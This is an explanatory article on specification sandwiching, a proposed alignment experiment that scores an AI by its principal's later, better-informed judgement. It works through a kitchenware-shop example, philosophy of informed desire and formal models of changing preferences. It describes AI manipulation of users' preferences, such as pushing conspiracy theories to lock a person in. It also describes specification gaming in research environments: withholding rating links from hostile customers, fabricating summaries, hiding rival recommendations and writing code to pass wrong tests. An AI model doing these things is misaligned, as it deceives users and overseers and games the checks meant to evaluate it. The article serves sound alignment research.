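# Specification sandwiching: testing whether an AI did what a person wanted by asking them again once they know better

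## What specification sandwiching is and where it came from

Specification sandwiching is a proposed design for experiments in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. A person first gives an AI an imperfect description of what they want. Later, usually with help, the same person understands better what they want and writes a better description. The experiment uses their judgment at that later point to decide whether the AI did well. The name comes from sandwiching, an older kind of experiment in which people with little expertise supervise an AI and experts check the result.

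Julian Michael (2024) introduced specification sandwiching in a short passage near the end of *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk he gave on 25 October 2024 at an alignment workshop in Santa Cruz. NYU's profile page, *Julian Michael*, lists him as a research scientist who works on ways of supervising AI systems. In the talk, he argues that something like specification sandwiching is necessary and roughly outlines how it might work. He reports no experiment of this kind, and no experiment or longer write-up under that name seems to have followed by December 2026.

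### An instruction followed to the letter

In an invented example, a woman who runs an online kitchenware shop instructs an AI assistant to "resolve complaints fast and keep customers happy". A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. Within a minute the assistant apologises, refunds the full price without asking for a photograph, and promises a replacement lid by Friday, though it has no information about stock. The customer leaves a five-star review, and the exchange is hard to fault if judged only by the instruction.

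The owner reads it later and is unhappy about both the promise and the refund, but for different reasons. She never wanted invented delivery dates and would have ruled them out on the first day if anyone had asked, but she didn't think to write that down. She would have approved the refund on the first day, because she believed then that a happy customer was worth the price of a kettle. She changes her mind only after a month of cases in which loud customers got their money back and patient ones got an apology. She now wants one refund rule for everybody and a person to look at the expensive cases.

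The owner is the *principal*, the person or group the AI acts for. A *specification* is any statement of what the AI should do, whether an instruction, a rule document, a scoring rubric or a set of rated examples. The owner's one-line instruction is the *first specification*. The longer version she writes after a month, with rules on honesty, refunds and when to pass a case to a person, is the *refined specification*.

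Michael's talk names the two kinds of shortfall. The *specification gap* is the difference between what the principal says and what they want at that moment, as with the invented delivery date. The *idealization gap* is the difference between what the principal thinks they want now and what they would want if they understood better, as with the refund. A more careful writer could have closed the specification gap on the first day, but no amount of care would have closed the idealization gap, because the owner would have precisely described a policy she later regretted.

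### Ordinary sandwiching and its need for an expert

Sandwiching began as a way around a problem in *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work they cannot fully check themselves. Researchers have proposed several *oversight methods*, such as debate, in which copies of an AI argue for competing answers and a person picks the winner. The problem is that people cannot tell whether these methods work when nobody can check the answers.

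Ajeya Cotra proposed a way out in 2021: test the method on work that some people can check and others cannot. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, credits the technique to her and traces an earlier hint of it to Irving and Askell in 2019. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, then worked the proposal out as an experimental protocol with three parties:

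- The non-expert participants understand the task and act in good faith, but lack some skill or knowledge without which they can neither do the work reliably nor supervise a model doing it.
- The model has most or all of the skill the task needs, but does not reliably apply it.
- The expert evaluators can judge the work properly, and they stay out of the experiment until the end.

Their example, taken from Cotra, is medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with a great deal of outdated research and uninformed social media writing. A group of people without medical training tries to get only sound advice out of it, by prompting or further training. They may not consult clinicians or the medical literature. Once they are convinced they have succeeded, clinicians review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of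 a model aligned under clinicians' careful supervision. Bowman and colleagues call this process the inner loop. In an outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the process until they can say whether any method of that type is good enough and, if not, how often and how badly it fails. The eventual aim is a method that works on the first attempt without experts checking the result.

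The protocol depends on a distinction between capability and alignment. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning (brief further training) on good examples, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but still performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task. Without this distinction, a bad result could mean either that the model was misaligned or that it lacked medical knowledge.

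Michael argues that if an oversight method lifts non-experts to the level of experts, that is some evidence that experts using the same method would make reliable judgements beyond what they could reach alone. This argument extrapolates from non-experts to experts, and a sandwiching experiment cannot itself check that step.

All of this requires a right answer that exists before the experiment starts. Researchers have found cheaper ways to get one than hiring a panel of specialists. Michael describes a common one from reading comprehension, in which the non-expert judges a debate about a short story without having read it, and the "expert" is anyone who has. Bowman and colleagues used no experts in their own trial and scored participants against the existing answer keys of two multiple-choice tests. Experts are also becoming harder to find for some work because, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal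 and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*, AI systems can now solve expert-level problems themselves.

The shop owner's refunds pose a different problem. An experienced customer service consultant could judge whether a reply was polite, lawful or likely to bring the customer back. But only the owner can decide whether to accept the loss on a kettle for the sake of goodwill, so no expert or answer key can supply the answer, and on the first day she has not thought about it herself.

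### Why Michael thinks better oversight is not enough

Most of Michael's talk is about debate and the evidence that it helps people judge correctly in some settings. Near the end, he considers whether solving the remaining problems with debate would also solve alignment.

One argument holds that truthfulness is "alignment-complete", meaning that whoever solves it also solves the rest of alignment, because a person can ask a truthful AI what the right thing to do is. Michael calls this a motte and bailey, which means defending a modest claim and then treating a much bolder one as established. The modest claim is that scalable oversight will arrive at any conclusion that a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful human would reach. The bold claim is that the resulting model will answer questions about values truthfully, including questions about what to do. He does not accept that the second claim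 follows from the first, because he thinks nobody has an oversight signal for answers to such questions.

There may be a truth about what the shop owner would decide after a month's experience, and a sufficiently capable and honest AI might be able to report it. The objection is that training needs someone to mark such reports right or wrong, and on the first day nobody can, not even the owner. A defender of the alignment-complete view could reply that honesty learned on checkable questions will carry over to uncheckable ones. Michael does not address that reply in the talk, but the disagreement probably depends on whether it is correct, which is at least partly an empirical question.

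He then describes how training usually works. A principal gives an instruction and the AI acts on it. A third party, the overseer, examines both the instruction and the action, perhaps with the help of debate or another oversight method, and rewards the AI for following the instruction. Much reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard technique for training chat assistants on people's ratings, works this way. The overseer never sees what the principal had in mind, so the reward tracks *instruction-following*. Michael cares instead about *intent alignment*, which means that the AI tries to do what its principal wants it to do.

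In the kettle case, a rater who sees only the owner's sentence and the assistant's reply has good reason to give a high mark, though a sensible rater might well guess that no shop owner wants invented delivery dates and mark the reply down. Guessing works much less well for wishes that vary from shop to shop, such as whether the assistant may offer a discount to a customer who threatens a bad review. Better debate would help the rater establish what the assistant did and whether its statements were true, but not how this owner feels about it.

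The natural fix is to replace the third party with the principal. She rates the replies herself, an oversight method helps her understand them, and the AI is rewarded for matching her preferences. Michael raises several problems with this. One is that oversight methods depend on the principal's values more than they seem to. A debater has to know what the judge cares about to know which arguments are worth raising, and principals care about different things, so no single debater will serve them all. Another is that people cannot rate everything, so developers train an AI model to stand in for the overseer. That is reasonable when the overseer applies norms that hold for everyone, as norms of evidence and truthfulness more or less do. But a model that stands in for principals has to represent a whole population of them, and it will go wrong when the people who use the AI after deployment differ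 from those in training.

He considers the idealization gap the biggest problem. People are often wrong about what they want, which he expects anyone who has written code to recognise. They can also be manipulated into situations they do not want, so an AI rewarded for their approval is a poor guide to what they want. Ideally the feedback would come from the principal's ideal self, but, as Michael says, no such person exists.

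Some of these objections are more serious than others. Finding debaters that fit different principals and stand-ins that cover a varied population looks like a matter of cost and engineering, and more data about individual users might help a lot. But more data of the same kind does not shrink the idealization gap. If the owner had rated ten thousand replies on the first day, the assistant would only have learned her first-day refund policy more exactly.

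### The proposal

Michael proposes using an experiment to produce something closer to the ideal self. The principal starts out naive. They can judge their immediate preferences, but these may differ from their ideal ones. They write a specification, which may not fully capture even what they want now. A second AI then takes them through a *reflection protocol*, a procedure that helps them understand what they want and how to say it. They finish with a better understanding and a better specification, and the AI under test is aligned to that specification.

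He does not spell out who occupies which layer of the sandwich, but the name suggests a fairly clear reading.

| | Ordinary sandwiching | Specification sandwiching |
|---|---|---|
| Less able party | A non-expert who lacks skill or knowledge | The principal before reflection |
| AI in the middle | A model that has the skill but does not reliably apply it | A model that could act on the refined specification if it had it |
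| More able party | An expert, who is somebody else | The same principal after reflection |
| Standard of correctness | The expert's evaluation, or an answer key | The principal's verdict after reflection, or *reference judgement* |

The middle row carries over the distinction between capability and alignment. If the shop's assistant handles refunds properly once it has the refined rules, then its earlier failures came from the information it was given rather than a lack of skill. This check is an inference from ordinary sandwiching, and Michael does not mention it.

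The match is imperfect because the reflective principal does not exist at the start. Researchers can recruit clinicians before an experiment and keep them separate until it ends, but the experiment has to create the reflective principal, with an AI's help. In ordinary sandwiching, the main worry about contamination is that the experts' knowledge reaches the non-experts early and makes the oversight method look better than it is. Here an AI can also influence the standard used to judge the results. Michael says the work will need hypotheses about what counts as manipulation and what counts as edification, as well as technical protections against manipulation, all of which are still to be developed. Asked where the correct labels would come from, he answered that the new specification should be better in the principal's own judgment once the process is over.

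Two later papers each share part of the proposal. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies a non-expert user who has an intent but cannot fully specify it or verify the outcome, which is close to Michael's starting point. But an expert provides the evaluation, so the user's own later view is not used as a standard. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), the specification changes when a model rewrites a flawed scoring rubric to fit its apparent intent, then produces a new response under the corrected version. No person reconsiders anything. The method might recover what the rubric's writer originally meant, but it cannot detect that the writer has since changed their mind.

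### Two experiments under one name

"Specification sandwiching" can describe two different experiments, and it helps to keep them apart.

In what might be called the *judge-later* version, researchers train the assistant on the first specification only, using whichever oversight method they want to test. The owner reflects separately, then grades the assistant's replies by her new standard, which the assistant has never seen. The result shows how far the oversight method can move an AI beyond its literal instructions and towards what the person turns out to want. The assistant could improve on the literal instruction by drawing on general knowledge of how shops treat their customers, or on considerations that came up in debate. It could not be expected to guess that the owner would settle on, say, forty pounds as the threshold for human approval of a refund. It is therefore more sensible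 to compare its score with that of an assistant trained on the refined specification than with a perfect score, much as Bowman and colleagues compare the non-experts' model with one that experts supervised.

In the *reflect-first* version, the owner works through the reflection protocol before anyone aligns the assistant. Researchers then train or instruct the assistant on her refined specification. This tests both whether the protocol improved her understanding and her statement of it, and whether the assistant follows that statement. A poor result could come from a failure of the protocol or of the assistant.

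Michael's wording fits the reflect-first version better, since he ends with having "aligned an AI to this understanding". But he introduces the idea as an experimental structure, and the analogy with ordinary sandwiching, where the more able party appears only at the end to judge, suggests the judge-later version. The workshop's organisers read it in a third way, as a method for aligning AI more closely with human intent and reducing manipulative tendencies (Tan, 2024, *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*). That goes further than the talk, in which protection against manipulation is one of the unsolved parts.

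The meaning of a good score depends on the version. In the judge-later version, a high score is informative about the oversight method if the refined specification stayed out of the assistant's training and the owner's reflection was sound. In the reflect-first version, an assistant can score well just by following the refined specification, and that score is worth little if the reflection protocol led the owner to accept a standard that any assistant could meet. For example, the second AI might persuade her that customers do not really mind a wrong delivery date, so she revises her rules, the assistant complies with them, and she declares herself satisfied.

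## Why a later judgement should count, and when it should not

When someone asked Michael how anyone would know that the refined specification was really better, he answered, "by the lights of the principal". He imagined a person who looks back, sees how mistaken they were at the start, and now has a much better idea of what they wanted. He conceded that an AI could definitely manipulate someone into thinking that. But he said that anyone who hopes to make progress on the problem has to believe that people sometimes say such a thing and are right. Researchers would then need to find out when people are right, and keep the process within those circumstances.

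If "better by her own lights" were the whole standard, the shop owner's verdict after a month would be correct by definition, and manipulation could change it but not make it wrong. Michael thinks manipulation can make it wrong, so he has to treat her verdict as evidence of what she really wanted, which can mislead. This doesn't settle exactly what the verdict is evidence of, or when to trust it.

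### The informed adviser

Philosophers have worked on the closely related problem of how to say what is good for a person whose own wants are unreliable. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, observes that people's wants often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of thought, as hindsight shows. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in reasoning about means and ends. On Railton's account, what is good for A is roughly what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place.

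Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but does not know it. Milk would make him worse, while clear liquids would make him better, though he would find them distasteful. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows all this, would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids.

Researchers should ask the shop owner what, knowing what she knows now, she would want the assistant to have done in the shop as it was on the first day. What she wants for the shop today may be different, because her position can also change over a month. If her supplier has started to reimburse her for cracked lids, she may now be happy to refund every kettle, but that doesn't show what she should have wanted when she paid for each refund herself. Railton does not ask what A+ wants for himself for the same reason. A+ is in a different position,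 since he already has all the information and so has no use for more.

Railton also holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus's advice reflects those facts rather than creating them. This fits Michael's concession, since an adviser who reports on facts can get them wrong. According to a passage in *Against Utilitarianism*, an online discussion of this literature, philosophers who appeal to idealised wants typically disagree with Railton and think that the idealised response constitutes the fact about value. On their view, a theorist has to rule out manipulated responses when describing the ideal conditions, but on either view someone has to say which conditions are good.

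Eliezer Yudkowsky brought a similar idea into AI in 2004 under the name *coherent extrapolated volition*. He proposed, roughly, that an AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, as far as those wishes agree with each other. Specification sandwiching is far more modest, and replaces the hypothetical ideal self with an actual person who has learned somewhat more. Researchers can talk to her, though she falls short of that ideal.

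Many philosophers doubt that the idea of an ideal self makes sense. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach unworkable. One difficulty is that an adviser who compares lives has to know what living each one is like, but remembering some lives can make it impossible to know this about others. Someone who remembers living in a city, for example, cannot find out what life is like for a villager who has never heard of cities. Rosati (1995) raised a related problem. What people can understand and care about depends on their character, so a self changed enough to appreciate every possible life might no longer have any authority over the person it is supposed to advise.

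These objections are much weaker against an experiment about refunds than against a theory of the good life, because the owner does not need to live every possible life to decide when a person should look at a case. But smaller versions of both problems remain. Railton suggests in a footnote that one could reach A+ through a series of small changes in belief, provided their order does not affect the final result, and he calls this a big "if". An owner who reads the angriest complaints before the accounts might settle on a different rule from one who reads the accounts first. If so, there is no single thing she "would want on reflection", at least about refunds. Researchers could test for this by varying the order across similar principals.

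In another footnote, Railton says that giving people the information they need to see their interests clearly, or even just asking them to reflect, may disturb the wants one hoped to measure. He does not think this justifies scepticism, but he thinks it calls for a theory of how this happens and for caution in the meantime.

Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that the information a fully informed self could reliably convey limits what it could reasonably want the actual self to want. The later owner can tell her first-day self that loud customers got refunds and patient ones got an apology, and her first-day self could reach the new rule from that. If she can say only that the new rule now feels right, something other than information has probably changed her judgement.

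### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The adviser theories barely cover the case where an AI helps to shape the adviser. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this case formally. The model builds on the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an AI that acts step by step. A Markov decision process consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

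Their *dynamic reward* version adds a set of cognitive states, written θ, that the person might be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each one has its own reward function. The transition rule now gives the next state of the world and the next state of the person together:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

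Here s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action and t is the time step. An action can therefore change the person who scores it. Carroll and colleagues call such a process *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In their example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and scores being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores it at +100. If the AI does nothing, Bob goes back to his old self. Doing nothing scores 0 in either state. No policy satisfies both versions of Bob. The original Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, and the believer would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing.

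The totals below apply these rewards to five steps, with Bob starting as his original self.

| Who scores step t | Quantity the AI maximises | Always show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | Σ R(aₜ; θ₀) | −500 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at that moment | Σ R(aₜ; θₜ) | −100 + 400 = +300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | Σ R(aₜ; θₙ) | +500 | 0 |

Scoring each step by Bob's view at the time has some philosophical support. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, a paper on desire and welfare, argues that a life should be judged by how the person feels about it while leading it. But this way of scoring gives the AI a reason to take one bad step for the sake of later gains. If it turns Bob into a believer, it makes up the initial loss after two steps and has a net gain from the third onwards. Carroll and colleagues see the same structure in recommender systems that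 maximise clicks over time, because each click comes from a user the system has already shaped.

Scoring by Bob's final view is worse, because his original objection no longer counts at all. Manipulating him can raise the AI's score even if the AI takes only one step. This standard rests on the same intuition as specification sandwiching, that people refine their views over time and judge best in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues place ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback close to this standard, since raters compare a model's outputs after reading them. They suggest this may help explain why models learn to flatter raters or hide information from them.

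The initial view looks safe in the table only because Bob starts as his original self. If he starts as a believer, the best policy under that view is to keep showing him conspiracies and to pull him back whenever he drifts away from them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because a locked-in Bob will repeat that he wants more. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, but once he is a poet he hates the life and scores every further step of it at −10. So an AI that follows a person's first wishes can change the person and make them miserable.

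A formula alone can't fix this, because a good change can produce the same numbers. Suppose a child hates the first piano lesson, comes to love playing, and would lose the taste for it if the lessons stopped. The scores could be identical to Bob's, yet many parents would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude more generally that the formal structure is sometimes not enough to determine the right standard.

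They compare eight notions of alignment in all. Besides the initial, real-time and final standards, there are five others:

- *Natural shifts* scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI. It gives up on the AI helping anyone to improve on that path, and it can still reward influence.
- *Constrained real-time* scores by the person's view at the time, but forbids the AI to alter how their preferences would have developed. In most of the examples this leaves doing nothing as the only option.
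- *Myopic* counts only the next step. Clickbait shows that influence can pay even then, and a short-sighted system is also less capable.
- *Privileged* picks one reward function as the correct one and scores everything by it. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition here. Someone has to make the choice and defend it.
- *ParetoUD* allows only policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as having no AI. Among these, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies.

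All eight standards either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of optimal behaviour when preferences change. Designers have to balance adding value cautiously, which risks favouring inaction, against making contestable decisions about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Their toy examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

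Which of the eight standards specification sandwiching resembles depends on who can affect the judge. If the shop's assistant is rewarded for the owner's eventual approval and also talks to her every day for a month, the experiment uses the final standard and has its worst problem, which is that the assistant can gain by manipulating her. If she reflects separately, the assistant cannot influence her state of mind when she judges it. Her judgement after reflection then works more like a privileged reward function, which the researchers chose because she has thought harder. Separating them moves most of the risk of manipulation to the second AI, which guides her reflection. Some of the risk also returns if researchers run the experiment many times and keep whichever guide produces the most satisfied owners.

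### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model and accept that AI systems will influence what people want. They propose constraints on that influence, two of which bear directly on a later judgement. Write τ for the whole history of the interaction and θₙ for the person's preferences at the end of it. *Reflective endorsement* requires that

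D(τ; θₙ) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is with the history, looking back from the end, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. D is high if the person would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. This is close to Michael's own criterion, and on its own it has the same weakness as Bob's final view: a successfully manipulated person is not dissatisfied.

*Bounded influence* is meant to guard against that. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with their expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀:

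Δₜ = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Σ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ for every t

Here d measures distance, B limits the total shift and δ limits the shift at any one step. The baseline depends on the setting. It could be minimal intervention or, in education, what a human tutor would do. For the shop owner, a natural baseline is what she would think after a month of reading her own inbox without help.

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it was legitimate. Persuading the owner that customers do not mind wrong delivery dates would be harmful but would change only one of her rules, while a month spent honestly studying the accounts might change most of them. The second AI is there to take her further than she would get alone, so a tight limit on how much her judgement may change would rule out much of its use, and a loose limit would leave room for the AI to steer her.

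Another of the constraints, *epistemic integrity*, handles that case better. It requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences should not be expected to grow. Whether customers mind wrong delivery dates is a factual question that can probably be answered from the owner's records, so researchers can check what the second AI told her. The constraint deliberately excludes moral disagreement, so researchers cannot use it to judge whether she was right to start caring more about fairness.

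Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the tolerances and the baseline for others to choose, and say that each choice carries normative commitments. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction. The formulas are therefore best read as a list of what an experimenter has to decide before a test can be run.

### Learning what one wants and coming to want something else

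The reason to trust the owner's later judgement is that she is better informed, but people's wants also change for other reasons. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish these kinds of change in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. In the easier case, a person gradually discovers their underlying preferences, or corrects false beliefs on which their stated preferences depended. An AI can then aim at what they would want if better informed, and perhaps also at what they would want after thinking harder.

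In the harder case, which Tan and colleagues call genuine value change, a person's informed preferences themselves change. The preferences can drift, or the person can decide to live differently or adapt to surroundings that may be oppressive or addictive. Tan and colleagues argue that the later preferences are then in no sense more informed or more rational than the earlier ones.

The owner's new refund rule could reflect better information or a change in what she cares about. Perhaps she always thought that customers with the same problem deserve the same treatment, but didn't know that her policy rewarded shouting. Then her later verdict corrects the earlier one by a standard she already held. Or perhaps a month of abusive emails has hardened her, and she now cares less about customers than she did. In that case there is no obvious reason to prefer her later verdict, though she may feel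 just as strongly that she now sees clearly. Real changes of mind are often a mixture, since learning that patient customers lose out might itself make someone care about fairness.

A rough way to tell whether the owner has learned more about what she wanted or now wants something different is to ask whether the facts alone would have changed her mind on the first day. If so, the idealization gap is a gap in knowledge, and it makes sense to say that the first specification missed what she wanted. Otherwise, it is more accurate to say that what she wants has changed, and that an assistant that did what she first wanted was not mistaken about what she wanted then.

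Tan and colleagues would go further and stop using preferences as the target for general-purpose assistants. They propose the ideal of a good assistant instead, with standards that society would have to agree on. Such an assistant does not assume it knows a person's preferences for certain, and it leaves hard choices to the person. It lets their values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people too. Respect for other people matters even in a small shop. After careful reflection, the owner might conclude that ignoring complaints about cheap items is profitable, because few people pursue them. The idea of informed preference doesn't rule this out, and Railton accepts that some people's informed interests might be repulsive. An assistant that followed the new rule would match her reference judgement and treat her customers badly. The experiment measures only whether the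 AI did what she wanted, so someone else has to represent the customers' interests.

### Present wants and moving targets

Some people reject any appeal to reflection. They use "intend" to mean what a person wants now, whether or not that person would endorse it after long reflection. Someone can want to keep the money in their bank account today even if a clever enough argument could eventually persuade them to give it away. On this view, the owner intended generous refunds on the first day and the assistant gave them. If it had refused a refund because it predicted that she would change her mind, it would have disobeyed her.

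This seems right as a point about how an assistant should behave, and Tan and colleagues' respect for hard choices suggests the same: an assistant that foresees her regret should mention it and let her decide. But the later judgement can still be useful, because people often want something now for the sake of a later result. The owner wanted quick refunds because she thought they would keep customers happy. If they mostly taught customers to shout, they did not serve the aim she had at the time. Some present wants are even about later ones. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order her a takeaway. The rule "do what she wants now" does not settle which request the assistant should follow.

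The objection does mean that researchers should keep two results separate. They can ask the owner to rate the replies on the first day, by what she wants then, and again after reflection. A reply that passes the first rating but fails the second followed her intent at the time, and just calling it "misaligned" would hide that. How often this happens still matters, because in these cases ordinary feedback trains an assistant to do things its principal will later regret.

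The second objection concerns specifications in general. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no method that optimises an AI towards a formal statement of values can produce robust alignment, meaning alignment that lasts through new capabilities, unfamiliar situations and greater autonomy. His first reason is that facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose. His second is that human values are plural and often have no common scale. His third is that an AI changes the world in which it operates, so the concepts in any fixed statement stop fitting. He gives the example of consent, where an assistant trained to obtain explicit approval may build up so much trust that users approve things they would otherwise have refused. He thinks the usual reply, to keep updating the statement, only creates a "moving trap", since each new version has the same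 problems. He also rejects meta-preferences (preferences about how to handle preferences), because they are values too and people disagree about them.

A refined specification is an update of this kind. Spizzirri's argument would count heavily against specification sandwiching if the method were meant to produce the final statement of what the owner wants. But the experiment only requires that the second statement be better than the first for a particular set of cases, and a third could be better still. Spizzirri describes his result as a ceiling on such methods, not a proof that they are useless, and allows that partial, iterative specification of processes and constraints may work in practice. A reflection protocol is arguably closer to this kind of specification than to a fixed list of values.

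His point about facts and norms is harder to answer. The owner's approval of a reply after a month is a fact about her. It becomes a standard of correctness only if we also assume that her informed view *ought* to decide how her shop treats refunds. Most people would probably grant this for a shop policy that few outsiders have a stake in. They would grant it less readily for a government's specification of a welfare system, where the people affected are not the principal. The data cannot establish this assumption, and the need for it limits which tasks suit the experiment.

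### When the later verdict can serve as the standard

The arguments above suggest some conditions for treating a later judgement as the reference. None of these works sets them out as a list, and some conditions matter more than others.

- The matter is the principal's to decide, and other people's claims either do not arise or have a separate test.
- She judges what the AI should have done in the original situation, with her new knowledge but without her new circumstances.
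- The AI under test has no part in her reflection, and the AI that guides her gains nothing from any particular verdict.
- What she learned along the way is true, as far as anyone can check, and she has not picked up false beliefs that support her new view.
- She can give reasons for the change that her earlier self could have understood. Where the reasons depend on a new value, researchers mark the case as a change of values and count it separately.
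- Similar principals who meet the same information in a different order mostly end up in the same place.

Even then, her verdict holds only for the time when she gives it. Kanwal and Tran note that endorsement depends on the endpoint chosen, and an owner who has seen how refunds turned out may judge differently from one who has only thought about them. A second interview some months later would show whether her view had settled.

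Researchers can sometimes still use part of a verdict that fails a condition. If the order of the information changes her refund threshold but never her view of invented delivery dates, they can use her judgement on the dates and leave out the threshold. A failure of the third or fourth condition is more serious, because it can affect every verdict and she may have no way of noticing it. She could be satisfied with her verdict even if someone had steered her, so researchers need other evidence, such as records of what the guiding AI told her and experiments on manipulation.

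## Choosing the task, the principal and the first specification

Researchers planning an ordinary sandwiching project look for a task with a trustworthy metric, so that they can tell at the end whether the model became more aligned. The model has to be capable of outperforming its supervisors on the task. Simple methods, such as training on the supervisors' ratings, should leave room for improvement, and someone should have a plausible idea for a better method.

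The requirements change when the standard is what a person wants. The metric for refunds has to come from the shop owner after she has reflected, so the task must be one she can come to understand better during the experiment. Refunds suit this well because a month of records shows who got money back and who didn't. She might well change her mind about the colour of the shop's logo too, but probably not because of anything she learned, so that would be a poor choice of task.

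The model's capability is easier to establish. Most current models would probably handle refunds well if researchers gave them the refined rules, though this still needs checking.

There may be no room for improvement, either because the owner doesn't change her mind or because the assistant already behaves as she later wants. For example, a well-trained assistant may refuse to invent delivery dates whatever its instructions are. No method could infer details such as her forty-pound threshold, so the most useful flaws are ones that a thoughtful assistant could notice from the instruction, the complaint and general knowledge of how shops work.

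The flaws also have to affect enough cases. A *changed case* is a test case on which the first and the refined specification lead to different verdicts. If 5 in 100 complaints are changed cases, a method that corrects half of them raises the owner's overall approval by only 2.5 percentage points, which a small study could easily miss. Researchers therefore need a task with many changed cases or a way to find them in advance.

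### What can be wrong with a first specification

The owner's one-line instruction, "resolve complaints fast and keep customers happy", can go wrong because it leaves something out, is badly worded, has a loophole, or depends on a preference she has not yet formed.

The invented delivery date is a case of omission, because the owner didn't write down that the assistant must not make things up. With bad wording, the instruction covers the case but can be misread. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a typical example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. In the shop, the owner writes "fast" because she doesn't want anyone to wait three days. The assistant takes it to mean that conversations should be short, and ends one before the customer has explained which of two pans arrived broken.

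A loophole lets the assistant score well on the owner's measure without achieving the goal behind it. Suppose she tells the assistant that she judges customers' happiness by their star ratings, and it then invites only the happy ones to leave a review.

An unformed preference is harder to spot. The owner has never considered whether a customer of ten years should get a refund that a first-time buyer would not, so any answer she gave on the first day would be close to a guess. Her early policy of generous refunds was also an unformed preference. She had an opinion about refunds, but she had not yet seen the cases that would test it.

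| Defect | What the assistant does | Her verdict if asked on the first day | Gap it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Promises a lid by Friday without checking stock | Wrong | Specification gap |
| Bad wording | Cuts a conversation short to be "fast" | Wrong | Specification gap |
| Loophole | Sends the review link only to cheerful customers | Wrong | Specification gap |
| Unformed preference | Refunds whoever complains loudest | Fine, or no clear view | Idealization gap |

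The third column is also the practical way to sort cases, because nobody can reliably tell from the instruction alone whether the owner forgot to mention something or had not yet thought about it. Researchers therefore need her first-day ratings here too. But asking for them may change what she wants, as Railton warned. To limit this, researchers can ask about a sample of cases and keep the rest for later. They can also question only half of the principals on the first day and compare how much the two halves change their views.

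Unformed preferences also affect what the assistant should be able to do in the experiment. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage from the 29 October 2026 revision. Under it, the assistant should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think longer, and it may raise such points. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. If the shop's assistant can only grant or refuse a refund, it can't raise these points with the owner. The task should let it send her questions, perhaps up to a limit so that it doesn't pass on every complaint.

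### Loopholes in eight environments

Loopholes are the best-studied of these defects. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight environments in which a model can score well by doing something it should not. The paper counts an action as *specification gaming* if it scores highly on the evaluation but the model's developers or users did not intend it.

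One environment resembles the kitchenware shop. The model answers complaints for a fictional software company and has instructions to end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. Another model plays either a friendly customer or a belligerent one. The gaming rate is the rate at which the model leaves out the link for belligerent customers minus the rate for friendly ones.

In the other environments, a model can:

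- log invalid sales to reach a quota;
- make up a summary of an article whose file is empty;
- hide an email that recommends a rival assistant;
- write code to satisfy a test that expects a wrong answer, in an easy and a hard version;
- pick a multiple-choice answer because it will score well, although it is incorrect in one version and misaligned in the other.

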